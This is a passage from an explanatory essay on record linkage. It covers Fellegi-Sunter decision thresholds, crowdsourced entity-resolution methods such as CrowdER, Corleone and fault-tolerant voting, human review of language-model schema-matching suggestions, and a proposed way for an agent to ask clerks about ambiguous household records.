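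Binette and Steorts explain that the user first chooses two tolerable error rates: the chance of linking two records that describe different things, and the chance of rejecting two records that describe the same thing. The program then ranks the possible comparison results by weight. It links record pairs from the top of the ranking down until the next result would produce too many false links, and rejects pairs from the bottom up until the next result would lose too many true matches. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves clerks fewer pairs to review.

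In the earlier example with surnames and phone numbers, two files each list the same 1,000 people, which gives 1,000 matching pairs and 999,000 non-matching pairs. Suppose the user tolerates one false link per 10,000 non-matching pairs and the loss of 1 percent of the matches.

| Fields that agree | Weight | Matching pairs | Other pairs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +16.38 | 855 | 10 | Link |
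| Phone only | +5.51 | 45 | 989 | Clerk |
| Surname only | +3.25 | 95 | 9,980 | Clerk |
| Neither | −7.63 | 5 | 988,021 | Reject |

The clerks have to read about 11,100 pairs to find 140 matches. If the user were willing to lose 10 percent of the matches, the program could also reject pairs that share only a surname. The clerks would then read about 1,000 pairs, but the program would lose another 95 matches, mostly records of people who had changed their phone number.

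These cut-offs treat every missed match as equally bad. Binette and Steorts describe a 1968 alternative by Tepping, which links a pair, rejects it or leaves it unresolved according to the expected loss. Tepping also suggested having clerks check a sample of pairs for each comparison result. With four fields that either agree or disagree, there are 16 possible results. The analyst finds which results contribute most to the total loss and divides those more finely, perhaps by separating rare surnames from common ones.

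Statistics Canada, where Fellegi and Sunter worked, still uses clerical review to measure the accuracy of its links. According to Binette and colleagues, its clerks inspect a sample of pairs, usually drawn separately from different ranges of weights, and two or more clerks may review the same pair as a quality check. The agency is also considering statistical models as a cheaper way to estimate accuracy, and it used one to set the similarity threshold for linking the 2021 censuses of agriculture and population.

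### Sending fewer pairs to people

Crowdsourcing let people buy thousands of judgments from online workers for a few cents each, but asking about every pair of records would still cost too much. *CrowdER* (Wang, Kraska and colleagues, 2012) first uses a program to discard pairs that are unlikely to match. The program scores each pair by dividing the number of words the two records share by the number of different words they contain altogether. "iPad Two 16GB WiFi White" and "iPad 2nd generation 16GB WiFi White" share four of seven words, so they score 0.57.

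The researchers tested this on product lists from two online stores, with 1,097 true matches among almost 1.2 million pairs.

| Minimum score | Pairs for people to judge | True matches among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 637 | 335 |
| 0.3 | 3,154 | 805 |
| 0.2 | 8,315 | 1,011 |
| 0.1 | 37,641 | 1,090 |
| None | 1,180,452 | 1,097 |

"CrowdER: Crowdsourcing Entity Resolution" used a program to score how similar product listings were, then had people check the 8,315 pairs that scored at least 0.2. The pairs were grouped into 508 tasks, each showing up to ten products, and workers marked the duplicates. Three workers did each task, for a total of $38.10. The results were much better than those of a trained matching program, although on a list of restaurants the two were about equally good. Making workers pass a short test first improved the answers, but the job then took 19.9 hours instead of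 4.5.

Another way to ask fewer questions is to infer some answers from others. If A matches B, then A matches C exactly when B does. If neither A nor C matches B, though, A and C may or may not match each other. Wang, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Transitive Relations for Crowdsourced Joins*, point out that the number of questions therefore depends on their order. If only A and B match, two questions are enough when that pair comes first, but all three are needed when it comes last.

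Their method asks about the most likely matches first. In a simulation on a set of academic references, with every question answered correctly, this cut the number of questions from 29,281 to 1,237. Reaching the minimum of 1,065 would have required knowing the matches in advance. They then ran the method with real workers, putting 20 pairs in each task.

| Data | Method | Tasks | Hours | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
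| References | Ask about every pair | 1,465 | 755 | 0.798 |
| References | Infer some answers | 52 | 32 | 0.743 |
| Products | Ask about every pair | 158 | 22 | 0.801 |
| Products | Infer some answers | 144 | 30 | 0.797 |

For the references, each answer settled about 28 pairs on average, because some papers had many records. One group had 102 records, so 101 answers could settle all 5,151 of its pairs. But the method also drew false conclusions from wrong answers, which lowered F1 by more than five points. The product groups were small, so inference settled few extra pairs and did little harm.

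### How one wrong answer spreads

*End-to-End Entity Resolution for Big Data* (2019), a survey, warns that many crowdsourcing methods assume workers never make mistakes, which amplifies any they make. A wrong "same" answer can join two groups, as the name-only restaurant record did. A wrong "different" answer can also spread. If a system has sorted photos of one building into groups of four and three, a single "different" answer between the groups rules out all 12 pairs, and the system never asks workers about the other 11.

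*Fault-Tolerant Entity Resolution with the Crowd* (Gruenheid, Nushi and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with four animal photos: a baby and an adult seal, and a baby and an adult sea lion. The adults are easy to tell apart, but the babies look alike. Suppose workers correctly match each baby with its adult and then vote three to two that the babies are the same species. A system that follows the majority puts all four animals in one group.

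Their system instead requires a lead of several votes, three in their tests, and asks more people if the lead is too small. It also counts indirect evidence. Suppose three workers matched each baby with its adult and four said that the adults differ. The chain from one baby through the two adults to the other baby is evidence that the babies differ. The system gives a chain the strength of its weakest link, here three votes, which cancels out the three direct votes that the babies are the same. A more thorough version also reopens settled pairs if later answers cast doubt on them.

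In one test, ten workers judged whether each pair of photos in a set of 266 showed the same landmark. The photos covered 13 landmarks in Paris and Barcelona. When two photos showed different landmarks, the workers wrongly answered "same" about 5 percent of the time. But most pairs showed different landmarks, so 37 percent of all "same" answers were wrong. An agent that treats one person's "yes" as proof of a match could therefore make many false merges even if its reviewers are usually right.

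With these answers, a majority-vote system that never rechecked its decisions found at most 21 percent of the true pairs. Increasing the votes per pair from five to nine hardly helped, although the same change had raised F1 from 0.12 to 0.69 in a simulation where workers missed 30 percent of matches at random. The real workers probably tended to miss the same difficult pairs, so the extra votes mostly repeated the same mistakes.

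Asking about different pairs worked better. The version that required a clear lead reached an F1 of 0.856 with 27,197 answers. The version that reopened settled pairs did worse at first because it asked fewer questions. When the researchers had it check more of the pairs between groups, for example two out of 12 instead of one, its F1 rose to 0.916 with only 23,918 answers.

### Choosing the next question

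People's answers can also train a program to judge the remaining pairs. In active learning, the program chooses which examples people label. *Corleone* (Gokhale, Das and colleagues, 2014) trains ten decision trees, each of which votes on whether two records match. Labeling a pair on which all ten agree would improve the trees little, so the system favors pairs on which they are closely divided. It sends 20 pairs at a time to workers, retrains the trees, and stops when their agreement levels off. Further training can make the trees less accurate, especially if some labels are wrong.

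| Data | Pairs labeled | Cost | F1 | F1 of a standard program with as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 274 | $9.20 | 0.965 | 0.076 |
| Citations | 2,082 | $69.50 | 0.921 | 0.871 |
| Electronics | 3,205 | $256.80 | 0.893 | 0.405 |

On the electronics data, the standard program reached an F1 of only 0.695 even with 36,076 labeled pairs. Corleone normally asks two workers about each pair and adds a third if they disagree. When it is measuring its own accuracy, it checks "match" answers more strictly, asking more workers until one side leads by three votes or seven people have answered. In simulations, F1 fell by 2 to 4 percent when workers were wrong 10 percent of the time. When they were wrong 20 percent of the time, F1 on the restaurant data fell by a further 28 percent, and costs across the three datasets rose by $250 to $500.

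Gruenheid and colleagues found that asking about the most uncertain pair first works best only when the answers are always right. When people make mistakes, a system that moves on after one or two answers makes too many wrong decisions. They prefer to collect enough votes to settle a likely match before starting on another, and to spread the remaining questions thinly over the unlikely matches. *Select Your Questions Wisely* (2017) describes a method that also allows for worker errors and chooses questions by how much they should improve the accuracy of the whole grouping.

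These methods all aim for a more accurate list or fewer questions, and none accounts for whether an answer would change what an agent does. The method by Jeffery and colleagues comes closer to doing so, because it ranks matches by their effect on the searches people run. For an agent, such a ranking is usually the better starting point. A match that is hard for every decision tree to classify can be checked later if neither record qualifies for a grant.

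### Reviewing a language model's suggestions

People who match fields between databases have a harder job than crowd workers comparing photos. Wang and colleagues, who built LLMATCH, describe manual matching as laborious and error-prone, and report that aligning two schemas can take two experts up to 500 hours. They cite a 2019 paper by Ackerman, Gal, Sagi and Shraga that proposes a cognitive model of human bias in matching. An office could check its own reviewers for such biases by including some fields whose correct matches are already known and asking reviewers how sure they are of each answer. If their "certain" answers are wrong as often as their "probably" answers, the agent should give both the same weight.

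LLMATCH tested whether a language model's suggestions help people match two schemas. Four people had two minutes per task, and their average F1 was notably higher when they could see the suggestions. LLMATCH also cites earlier work in which a language model cut the cost of labeling by up to 81 percent.

Four people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the models were much weaker than current ones. The experiment also measured how much a model helps a person, but an agent's developers need to know how much a person improves the model's results. Suppose a model matches 80 of 100 fields correctly, and a person working alone has time to match only 50. A person who accepted every suggestion would score 80 and seem to have benefited greatly, but would have corrected none of the model's errors.

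The experiment therefore can't show whether reviewers defer to a machine. A better test would mix wrong suggestions with right ones and count how many of each the reviewers accept. It could also have some reviewers answer before they see the suggestion. If those reviewers catch more errors, agents should hide their guesses until the person has answered.

The newest systems need less human work. In the Walmart system, an expert's correction to one matching rule can affect thousands of pairs. Kirlik and colleagues used a stronger model to settle disputed fields, and it did much of what a clerk would once have done. But a stronger model still may not account for a business's unwritten rules, so Buss and colleagues want people to keep checking.

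### Mistakes that reviewers can't fix

A reviewer can't approve a match that the software never proposes. In the CrowdER product test, the filter discarded 86 true matches, so even perfect workers could have found only 92.2 percent of all true matches. Checking the discarded pairs at random would find about one match per 13,600 pairs. Lowering the filter's minimum score from 0.2 to 0.1 recovers 79 of the 86 matches, or one per 371 extra pairs. Another option is to let reviewers search the whole database for a household's records, as in the patent study.

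Reviewers also can't correct a mistaken category if they use it themselves. In Corleone, users write a short instruction telling workers what counts as a match, and the sample question offers the answers "yes", "no" and "not sure". At the grant office, those options would cause the same problem as the question about the shop, where a truthful "no" misled the agent. A "something else" option would help, unless the clerk also assumes that every address is a household.

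Sometimes the records don't show whether two entries describe the same person. Binette and Steorts reproduce two records from El Salvador's civil war, for Julian Andres Ramos Rojas and "Jiliam Rmaos", with the same date of death and the same municipality. The spelling "Rmaos" came from software that read photocopied lists, so someone with the photocopy could correct it. Even with the spelling corrected, the records might describe one man, or a father and son who died on the same day. More reviewers looking at the same two records would still be guessing. The agent needs a fact from outside the records, like the street name that customers supplied in the retail test.

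A reviewer who doesn't know the goal may also answer the wrong question. In one of Corleone's sample questions, workers decide whether two Kingston HyperX memory kits match, one with 4 gigabytes and the other with 12. The kits are different products for a store reordering stock, but they could be the same for a store counting the product lines it carries. Two workers with different purposes in mind could disagree without either making a mistake, and a majority vote would hide why they disagreed.

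### A procedure for an agent

These results suggest how an agent could ask for help with its list. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but not the whole procedure with an agent that acts on the answers.

| Step | What the grant agent would do | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rank open questions by their effect on the goal | Ask about r3 before a doubtful record that can't affect any grant | Jeffery and colleagues tested this for database searches, using only correct answers |
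| Show the competing candidates | Show r3 beside the records of household A and any other possible match, and offer "separate household" and "something else" | CrowdER's workers did about equally well with pairs and groups. The effect of a "something else" option is untested |
| Record the answer and the reason | Save "separate household, has its own lease", with the date and the goal | CrowdER had an optional box for reasons, but its designers didn't test whether reasons helped |
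| Review the answer when the goal changes | Check whether the reason still applies | Untested. Gruenheid and colleagues reopened answers that conflicted with later ones |

The agent can rank the questions by calculating the value of each answer, as it did for r3. Ordinary software should probably do this calculation, because language models chose questions poorly in the tests by Tang and colleagues. The agent should also reserve some questions for a random sample of the records it is confident about. Otherwise it will never learn of mistakes it is completely confident in.

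The clerk needs to know the goal to apply the right definition of a household, so the agent should say that the question concerns a grant for each group of people who live together and share money. It should not say which answer it expects, because the clerk might simply agree. Before an expensive or irreversible action, the agent could also ask a second clerk, and preferably show that clerk different evidence, such as the lease instead of the application form.

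Corleone already has a limited way of deciding when to reuse an old answer. It saves workers' answers and reuses them when the same pair comes up again, but only if the pair has enough votes for the new purpose. Two votes may be enough to train the decision trees but too few to measure accuracy. An agent could likewise rely on one clerk's earlier answer to send a leaflet, but ask for a second opinion before cutting off someone's water.

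A person's correction can be wrong for a new goal that needs a different definition of the entity, and more votes won't fix that. Suppose a clerk confirms that two roommates are separate households because they share no expenses. Later, the city decides to deliver one recycling bin to each address. An agent that saved only "different" will deliver two bins. If it also saved the reason, it can see that the clerk's answer was about expenses and that the roommates need only one bin.
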